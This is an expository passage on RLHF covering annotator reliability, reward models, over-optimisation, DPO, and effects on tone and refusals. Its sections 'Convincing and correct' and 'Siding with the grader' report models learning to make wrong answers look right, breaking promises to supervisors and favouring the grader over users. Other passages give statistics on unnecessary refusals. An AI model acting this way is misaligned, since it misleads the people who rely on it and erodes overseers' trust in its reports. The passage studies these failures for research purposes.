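To tell these apart, the researchers propose checking whether an annotator answers consistently when the substance stays the same. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it, swap the order of the replies, or ask several questions about the same value. For an annotator $a$ who sees a set of items $X$ under two conditions, $c_1$ and $c_2$, consistency on a numerical scale is

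$$
C_a = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mathbf{1}\left[\,|r_a(x,c_1) - r_a(x,c_2)| \le \tau\,\right]
$$

Here $r_a$ is the score, and the bracket is 1 if the two scores differ by at most a tolerance $\tau$, such as 15 points out of 100. For comparisons, it is 1 if the annotator chooses the same reply twice, so guessing gives a value of about 0.5.

Few public datasets include the repeats that these tests need, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to use ratings of single items, which bear only indirectly on comparisons. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots rated by the people who had them, they found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical replies scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. They looked only at inconsistent scores, so these counts don't show how common each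 kind is overall. They also called a case a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible reason for a preference, but a careless click could produce the same scores.

One test of whether rewording a prompt changes its rating used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were without seeing model replies. For three pairs of prompts judged to mean the same thing, 70.8% of people's paired scores were within 15 points of each other, but 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, so some of the gaps may reflect differences in meaning that annotators thought were real.

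The paper's best-known result, that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts, uses a different measure. For each annotator $a$ and theme $t$, such as privacy or self-harm, the researchers calculated

$$
R_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}^{\mathrm{rand}}_{a}(t)\right]}
$$

The ratio divides the variance of a person's scores within the theme by the variance expected in an equally large random selection of that person's scores. A high ratio counts as inconsistency. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts an average of 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did. The researchers then repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Using only consistent annotators changed the majority judgment for 17 of the 150 prompts (about 11%),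 and using only inconsistent ones changed it for 11. The 18.6% figure seems to add these together, since 28 is about that share of 150.

Even this smaller figure needs caution. The ratio compares scores for different prompts on one theme, so an annotator who carefully separates mild requests from dangerous ones can look inconsistent. The dataset also makes changes more likely. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), which reuses the ratings, reports that PluriHarms was built to favour prompts of intermediate harm. The experiment shows that the choice of annotators can decide a contested label. It gives little reason to think the stricter annotators were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

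They also concede that many RLHF tasks probably measure stable preferences, particularly when one reply is clearly better. Other studies support this. When Hosking and colleagues showed annotators a reply to the request alongside one meant for a different request, annotators rated the mismatched reply lower more than 97% of the time. *ReFigBench* (2026) compared people's choices between reconstructed scientific figures with an AI judge's scores. People and the judge agreed 46.7% of the time when the judge scored the figures less than two points apart, and 87.0% of the time when the gap exceeded ten points.

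Combining many judgments can also cancel random errors. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 researchers cast more than 6,000 votes on research ideas written by language models. Rankings of the models based on random halves of the panel had an average correlation of 0.980 with the full ranking. A developer can therefore use individually unreliable judgments to learn which model people generally prefer. But adding more annotators won't help if the same feature of a reply misleads most of them.

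### Confidence and factual errors

Confident wording is one such feature. Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions that changed how confident their replies sounded. They asked annotators to mark factual errors and to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, then themselves carefully checked a sample of the replies. The table excludes refusals to answer.

| Hidden instruction | Replies with factual errors, according to annotators | Replies with factual errors, according to the researchers |
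|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Annotators reported the fewest errors in the confident replies, where the researchers found the most. Each of the researchers' figures is based on at most about 60 replies, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could be chance, but the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be chance. The cautious replies probably contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. A reward model trained on such judgments could learn to favour confidence even when confident replies are no more accurate.

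In a separate experiment, one group of annotators checked replies for ten kinds of error while another group rated overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because a refusal is easier to notice than a wrong date. First impressions also seemed to affect the error checks. Annotators marked more factual errors in replies meant for a different request, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false.

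The models in that study are now old, but newer ones benefit from confidence too. In *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), people shown pairs of misleading replies said they would be more likely to follow the more firmly committed one 78% of the time. Conversation doesn't necessarily help people spot falsehoods either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports no evidence that assistants were more persuasive when arguing for true claims than for false ones, though the conversations lasted only 1.2 minutes on average.

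Annotators also tend to favour replies that agree with them, are longer or use more formatting. Developers can remove some of these influences before anyone judges the replies. For example, *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had models answer researchers' questions in plain text, without bold type or bullet points. Confidence is harder to remove because readers need to know how certain an answer is.

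### Attempts to improve the judgments

Clearer rules and training can increase agreement. In *SciEval* (2026), two education researchers scored the same 29 science lessons before and after discussing their disagreements and refining the rules, and their agreement rose from 60.6% to 89.7%. Some of this gain may have come from seeing the lessons a second time, but their agreement reached 95% in a later check. Judging lessons against fixed criteria is easier to standardise than choosing between two chatbot replies. Higher agreement also doesn't always mean better judgment, since both people may have learned the same mistaken rule.

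A detailed checklist can also change what annotators value. Hosking and colleagues found that people who checked for specific errors before giving an overall score gave those errors more weight in the score. This is useful if the checklist covers what matters to users, such as factual accuracy, but annotators may pay less attention to qualities it omits, such as whether users can follow the advice.

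Experts can check claims that other annotators would miss, but they disagree on matters of degree. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed criticisms of research papers. When two of them assessed the same criticism, they agreed almost perfectly on whether it was correct and had enough evidence, but only moderately on how significant it was. Neither this study nor *SciArena* shows how much better experts are than ordinary annotators at the same task. A housing lawyer could spot a wrong deadline in an answer to the tenant's question, but may be no better than other annotators at judging which explanation a worried tenant would understand.

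Repeating items is a cheap way to find unreliable answers. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would cost $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, each separated from the original by 20 or more other items. Developers can't easily replace these checks by hiring certain kinds of people, because age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in annotators' consistency. But repeats won't reveal someone who consistently misunderstands the task. For example, one annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. To detect such differences, developers need to interview annotators or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

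AI judges are cheaper and usually more consistent than human annotators, and some match them well. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed with one another almost 80% of the time on which reply was better, while agreement between people and AI judges reached 90.33%. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), an evaluation of a product for scientific research, reports a similar pattern using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two AI judges' agreement with the experts averaged 0.59 and 0.55, while the experts' agreement with each other averaged 0.48. The evaluators warn that matching a panel that disagrees so much doesn't make the AI judges better than the experts.

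AI judges may also be less susceptible than people to some influences. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels identifying a text's author as a person or an AI swayed people's judgments of its logic more than models' judgments. However, AI judges in *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, which suggests that they may share errors. If they do, adding more judges would do little to correct those errors.

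AI judges do worse when the right choice depends on what a particular person wants. The best AI judge that Zhao and colleagues tested matched 65.1% of researchers' choices between answers to scientific questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge with access to a user's stored information predicted their strong preferences only 59.6% of the time. AI judges chose the personalised reply far more often than users did. Accuracy rose to 72.8% when the researchers instead used other users' choices to learn how much weight to give 12 features, including unwarranted personal assumptions.

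## Reward models and reinforcement learning

InstructGPT's reward model learned from annotators' rankings of replies to about 33,000 requests. Ouyang and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 requests that had no human labels, so the reward model's scores determined which new replies counted as good.

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a different output: one number for a whole reply, instead of a probability for every possible next token. Annotators' comparisons don't contain that number, so developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

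$$
P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big)
$$

Here $r(x,A)$ is the score of reply A to request $x$, and $P(A \succ B \mid x)$ is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B. The logistic function, $\sigma$, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference of 0.8 implies a 69% chance that the annotator prefers A.

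Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices more probable. Over $M$ comparisons, where $y_i^+$ is the reply the annotator preferred and $y_i^-$ is the other one, the loss is

$$
L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)
$$

If the annotator chose A in the example, the comparison adds 0.37 to the sum, and training pushes the two scores apart. If the annotator chose B, it adds 1.17, and training pushes the scores together more than twice as hard. If annotators choose A 69 times out of 100, the pushes cancel out when the scores differ by 0.8.

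Only the difference between scores matters, so 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the same choices as well as 1.2 and 0.4. The model also assumes that one scale underlies everyone's choices. Under the model, if A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, A must beat C 83% of the time. Like an agreement rate, the difference in scores doesn't show whether annotators are unsure or firmly want different things.

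### The objective and its exact solution

Researchers call the chatbot in training the policy, written $\pi$, and the version it started from the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The training objective weighs the policy's scores against its distance from the reference model:

$$
\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)
$$

The expected reward is the average score of the policy's replies. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, as the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over those replies. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the policy more often produces replies that the reference model rarely produces. Beta controls how heavily training penalises this divergence, so a smaller beta means stronger optimisation.

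The best policy has an exact formula:

$$
\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}
$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. By this formula, the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Training can't change $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

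Ideal RLHF therefore reweights replies that the reference model can already give. If one reply scores one point higher than another, RLHF multiplies its probability relative to the other's by about 2.7 when beta is 1, and by about 55 when beta is 0.25. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimisation makes a trait, such as agreement with the user, more common exactly when replies with that trait have a higher weight $e^{r/\beta}$ on average than replies without it.

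### Over-optimisation in three replies

Suppose the reference model can give only three replies to the tenant who wants a deposit back. A vague reply, which suggests contacting the landlord, has a true value of 0. A sound reply, which gives the correct steps, has a true value of 1. A showy reply gives the same steps at greater length but confidently states a wrong deadline, so its true value is 0.5. The annotators tended to miss such errors, so the reward model scores the vague reply 0, the sound one 1 and the showy one 2.

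This reward model orders two of the three pairs correctly, and its scores correlate with the true values at 0.65 across the reference model's replies. The figures in the table come from the exact solution.

| Policy | Vague reply | Sound reply | Showy reply | KL divergence | Expected reward | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
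| Beta = 1 | 18% | 29% | 53% | 0.32 | 1.35 | 0.56 |
| Beta = 0.5 | 4% | 16% | 80% | 0.92 | 1.76 | 0.56 |
| Beta = 0.25 | 0.1% | 3% | 97% | 1.47 | 1.97 | 0.51 |

Mild optimisation helps because it mostly replaces the vague reply. The true value peaks at 0.57, when beta is about 0.67. At that point the vague reply is rare, and further optimisation mainly replaces the sound reply with the showy one. The true value then falls towards 0.5 while the expected reward keeps rising towards 2, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress. A beta of 4 would be too cautious, and the true value would reach only 0.45.

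*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through a similar case and stresses that the reference model rarely gives the over-rewarded reply. The mistake is therefore hard to catch in advance, because the reply will seldom appear in the comparisons.

### PPO, best-of-N and DPO

Nobody can compute the exact solution for a real chatbot, because $Z(x)$ covers every possible reply. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, approaches it by trial and error. Once the reward model has scored a batch of the policy's replies, the software subtracts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from each score, so a reply earns less if the policy now gives it much more often than the reference model would. PPO then makes the tokens in better-than-expected replies more likely and the tokens in worse-than-expected ones less likely. For each token,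 it maximises

$$
\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)
$$

Here $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the reply, and $A$ is how much better the result was than expected. When $A$ is positive and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a common choice, making the token more than 1.2 times as likely as it was does not increase the objective further. This clipping limits each step, whereas beta limits the total distance from the reference model. The policy then writes new replies and the cycle repeats.

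Training should settle when every reply has the same reward after the penalty. In the example with a beta of 1, the showy reply's probability has risen from 20% to 53%, so the penalty takes 0.97 from its reward of 2. The vague reply's probability has fallen from 50% to 18%, which adds 1.03 to its reward of 0. Both now have a reward of 1.03, so moving probability from one to the other gains nothing. A real run only approaches this point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls PPO one approximate optimiser of the objective and lists what has to go right, including the fit of the reward model, the sampling of replies and the assignment of credit to individual tokens.

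Best-of-N selection leaves the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot writes $N$ replies to each request, and the user receives the one with the highest score. A larger $N$ optimises more strongly. The divergence from the reference model is about $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which is 0.6 for 4 replies and 5.9 for 1,000. In the three-reply example, choosing from 4 replies gives a true value of 0.64, higher than with any beta, but choosing from 16 gives only 0.51. The method is simple, but the developer pays for $N$ replies to every request.

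Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, needs neither a separate reward model nor trial and error. It rearranges the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the policy: $r(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same request, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels out. Developers can then train the policy directly on each comparison:

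$$
L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)
$$

With a beta of 0.5, a reward difference of 0.8 between A and B means that the policy's odds of giving A instead of B are about five times the reference model's. DPO takes less compute than PPO because it trains on stored pairs, much as instruction tuning trains on stored replies, but those pairs may not resemble what the policy writes as it changes. The loss also depends only on how the likelihoods of the two replies change relative to each other, so training can make the better reply less likely if the worse one's likelihood falls further. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists this failure as likelihood displacement.

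### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the pattern in the three-reply example on GPT-3 models. Having people judge enough replies would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took their place. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used these to train and test smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against each small model and tracked what the large one, which they called the gold model, made of the replies. The gold score rose and then fell while the small model's score kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

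$$
R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)
$$

The constant $a$ describes how fast the score improves at first, and $b$ describes how fast over-optimisation reduces that gain. Their values differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 replies per request, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons generally led to better gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. Changing the beta of the KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the reference model, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

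They also considered why the gold score falls. If the reward were the true value plus random noise, choosing high-scoring replies would still favor good ones, but less efficiently. If the true value and the noise were normally distributed with equal variance, the true value would rise by an average of half a point for each extra point of reward, and would never fall. A decline suggests that errors are concentrated in the highest-scoring replies, as they would be if annotators consistently mistook confidence for accuracy.

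DPO has the same problem even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same kind of curve for DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences instead of the gold score to measure quality. Correcting for reply length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, the decline can begin before training has gone through all the comparisons once.

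More recent models still over-optimise, but more data delays it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-N could reach with up to 8,192 replies per request. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. If that pattern continued, a further gain half as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would require about 15 million comparisons in total. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well and implies about 7 million. Either number would be expensive for a developer who pays people to make comparisons.

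Both this study and Gao's used a model in place of people. That is a sensible way to draw the curves, but it leaves open where the peak lies for real users. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted replies that a chatbot had already written, and did not train the chatbot itself.

### Convincing and correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues used PPO to train one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more when they were right. The story model gave an argument for each answer. One reward model for this task had learned from the general preferences of chatbot users, and another from people's judgments of such arguments. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest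 tests, which imitated how the evaluators checked code.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

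Correctness barely changed, but the models had become better at making wrong answers look right. On the stories, they made up more believable quotations and statistics and argued more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

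In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the study's code had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models had not received the stories. The chatbot therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could score arguments only on how they sounded. Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on general preferences, this time with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

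In a reply published with another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues say that cutting long inputs is common, and that they withheld the stories to imitate judges who have no time to check a long source. That fairly describes many annotators, but their paper had presented the setup as standard. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the programming task. Cutting affected about a third of the programming problems, but they doubt that it explains most of the effect on that task.

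The study is therefore good evidence that RLHF can teach a model to persuade when the reward doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but only weak evidence that this usually happens. A reward model that scores advice on tenancy deposits without access to the local rules has much the same problem as one that scores answers about a story without access to the text.

### Siding with the grader

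A model can also learn to work out what is being rewarded and aim for that, whatever its users or developers want. This is hard to detect because the grader, the automated process that scores the model, usually rewards what they want too. To test for it, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented articles and memos saying that the grader rewards one thing and that users or OpenAI's leadership want the opposite. They trained a second copy on the same material with the preferences swapped. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose preferences the model follows.

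They first used harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions followed the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whether the documents put the grader in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed much less between versions when the conflict was between any two of the other three.

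In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the job finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

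The late version already broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before it was trained on any documents, so the 9% figure is more informative. The model became honest when the documents said that the grader rewards honesty, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified which of the three a model had been trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks the user-pleasing model was measured as slightly favouring the grader. The method may therefore overstate how far a model prefers the grader to its users. A constant bias would not explain why the preference grew during training.

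The results apply to coding tasks and to versions of o3 without safety training, and the grader in the documents was an automatic check on code. The results don't show that a chatbot trained on annotators' preferences does the same in conversation. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the same model might follow simple rules about what satisfies users in ordinary chat but reason about its grader in tasks that resemble its training.

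### Countermeasures and their costs

The simplest protection against over-optimisation is to stop earlier or raise beta, but both sacrifice some real improvement. The developer also has to pay people to judge replies during training, because the reward doesn't show when to stop. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the fault. Some large recent training runs have dropped the penalty, including one that used rule-based rewards to train reasoning, where moving far from the starting model may be an advantage.

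Developers could also estimate in advance how much optimisation is worthwhile. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, start with a few hundred items that several people have rated. From these they calculate two numbers, $A$ and $B$, and predict that people's ratings will improve by

$$
A\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}+B\,\mathrm{KL}
$$

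$A$ reflects how closely the reward tracks people's ratings, and a negative $B$ means the gains soon start to level off. On held-out summaries, translations and stories, using both predicted the gain better than using $A$ alone. The formula works only for mild optimisation. In the three-reply example, it predicts a gain of 0.17 in true value at a beta of 1, close to the actual 0.16, but at a beta of 0.25 it predicts 0.21 and the actual gain is 0.11. When Choi and colleagues trained a model with DPO, it achieved only about half the gain that the exact solution would give at the same divergence.

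A better reward model addresses the cause. Training it on more comparisons helps, but Aouad and colleagues measured steeply diminishing returns. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons slows over-optimisation, though each round brings less improvement. The survey also reports that reward models that reason before they score do better on validation tests, but that this advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers train a chatbot against them.

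Another option is to combine several reward models and distrust replies on which they disagree. Work cited by Aouad and colleagues found that this reduces the problem without eliminating it. It also multiplies the computation needed for scoring, and it can't correct a mistake that all the models learned from the same annotators. Giving the reward model the information it needs to recognise a correct answer is more direct, but that can also take a lot of computation. Each of Chandna and colleagues' training runs with full stories took about three days on eight high-end processors.

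Optimisation can also damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made their models worse at some reading comprehension and translation tests. They recovered most of the loss by continuing to train on ordinary text alongside PPO, and annotators didn't like the replies any less. This extra training protects existing abilities but doesn't correct the reward.

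These measures are less useful against a model that optimises for its grader's approval. If it predicts the grader correctly, it receives full reward, so training does not penalise it. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend checking for this during training as well as after release. Their check on coding style required 36 separately trained copies of each version of o3.

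## Effects on tone, refusals and social norms

Training on comparisons changes how a chatbot lays out an answer. Lambert, in *Beyond “Just Style”*, prints two replies to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" from the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. The instruction-tuned model answers in four plain paragraphs. After training on comparisons with DPO, the same model gives similar information with 13 list items, bold labels and separate headings for applications and challenges. The reply is about twice as long, even though the developers used a form of DPO that corrects for length. One pair of replies can't show how large the change is on average, but it does separate the effect of DPO from that of earlier training, which both models share.

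Lambert's explanation is that people who judge replies quickly find long ones more thorough, helpful or trustworthy, and that RLHF fits the model to the average annotator. AI judges add to the effect. Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* (2024) describes how developers of open models had GPT-4 choose between replies. GPT-4 tends to favour long replies in its own style, so most of the preferred replies came from OpenAI's models or resembled theirs, while many of the rejected ones came from weaker models. Training on these pairs made models more likely to write in OpenAI's style. The KL penalty didn't prevent this, because a model can change a lot while staying close to the original on the requests where developers measure the distance. The stronger models presumably wrote better answers as well as longer ones, so training on the pairs encouraged both quality and length.

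Some developers tuned their models too heavily for chat scores. AlpacaEval and WildBench, two automatic tests of chat quality, now correct for length so that wordy models don't gain an advantage. Alibaba reported that DPO improved its first Qwen models' results with human judges but lowered their benchmark scores. According to Lambert, Olmo 3's developers chose a version that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning over those with the highest chat scores.

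A chatbot's manner is part of what people want from it. Lambert points out that a book can become a bestseller by retelling familiar material well, and that users would still gain something if RLHF only made chatbots more fun. He credits personality for the high ranking of Meta's Llama 3 chatbots on Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous replies. Those chatbots were more succinct than other models of the time, so users don't simply reward length. But Starling Beta, another open model, rose ten places after RLHF that lengthened its replies, and Lambert thinks the extra length helped. Numbered steps may help a tenant who wants a deposit back, but they make the deadline harder to find for someone who needs only that.

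### Warmth and accuracy

Developers also train for warmth on purpose. Anthropic says it trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically, although it regards human-like behaviour in general as mostly a default that developers don't have to instil. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether such training changes more than the tone. They took 1,617 real conversations, made the assistant's replies warmer while trying to keep the content the same, and tuned five chatbots on the results: GPT-4o and four open models. They then compared each chatbot with its original version on questions with right and wrong answers.

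The warm versions made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. The *Nature* version of *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports increases in error rate ranging from 4.9 percentage points on general trivia to 8.6 on medical questions. The average increase was 7.4 points, on top of original error rates between 4% and 35%. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, where agreeing is a form of sycophancy. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but none of the four sets shows an average increase that large, so those figures probably describe particular models and conditions.

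Several checks suggest that warmth caused the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, and refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but after correcting for length, the average increase in errors was still 7.0 points. Ibrahim and colleagues also tuned three of the chatbots on the same conversations with replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These "cold" versions had error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than the originals. Instructing two of the models to be warm, without training, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

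The experiment doesn't show that kindness itself makes a model less accurate. The warm style combined empathy with informality, words like "we" and language that validates the user, and a model that learns to validate users' feelings may also learn to validate their claims. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in other ways. They also used only imitation training, so the results show what effect warm example replies can have, but not how much accuracy a model loses through RLHF when annotators prefer warm replies. A developer could try to avoid the loss by writing examples in which the assistant sympathises with a distressed tenant and then corrects the tenant's mistake about the law.

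### Refusing, and how to refuse

Developers can teach a chatbot to refuse requests with the same kind of comparisons that teach style. According to Interconnects, when the chatbot should turn down a request, the preferred reply is a refusal and the rejected one complies. Developers can also make refusal the worse reply to a harmless request that merely sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The difficulty is teaching the model to tell the two kinds of request apart.

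Current models seldom refuse ordinary requests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Beam refused 2.3% of them, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Some of the prompts may have been harmful, so some refusals may have been appropriate. But Beam was less likely to answer harmless requests that touched on safety topics, which suggests that unnecessary refusals mainly affect people who ask about sensitive subjects. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology requests, three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. A biologist could therefore find a chatbot nearly useless for work even though most users rarely see it refuse.

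Training doesn't cause every refusal a user sees. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gives separate figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the classifier that screens requests to it. On OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult test of unnecessary refusals, the classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts and the model refused another 6.2%. Almost three-quarters of the apparent refusals came from the classifier, and retraining the model wouldn't remove them. Measured refusal rates also depend on how researchers count refusals. On a larger set of prompts, searching for stock phrases at the start of replies gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while a judge found 20.9%, because the model often opened with such a phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, which refuses more conversationally, the search found 7.0% and the judge 11.5%.

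Even when a refusal is justified, its wording affects the user. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, which complied fully or partly 21% of the time. They sorted the refusals by whether the reason given was inability, company policy or ethics. Most models mainly gave ethical reasons, which blame the person asking. People usually soften a refusal with an apology, a hedge or an explanation, and lose some standing by doing so. The models mostly softened theirs by offering or supplying a safer alternative, and the 77 refusals that Li and colleagues checked by hand contained no hedges.

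Earlier research that Li and colleagues cite found that users consider brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that inform or redirect them, so informing or redirecting users probably helps. Li and colleagues worry that moralising could shame or provoke someone who raises a sensitive subject. But they didn't ask users how moralising refusals felt, and a moral objection may be the right response when someone wants help hurting another person. They also compared finished models, so the results don't show which stage of training produced the moral tone.

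When a chatbot does answer, training can make it hedge more or less. OpenAI's guidelines favored humility, which encourages hedging, but annotators miss errors in confident replies, which encourages the model to hedge less. Neither effect depends much on whether the model is likely to be right, so a chatbot could end up hedging on easy questions and sounding certain on hard ones.

### Less varied replies

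A base model that answers the same request 16 times tends to give quite different answers, while a tuned model tends to give much the same answer in different words. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced this change through the published stages of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They used a separate model to measure how much the 16 replies differed in meaning, and averaged the results over 15 tasks, including summaries, code, stories and contested questions. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

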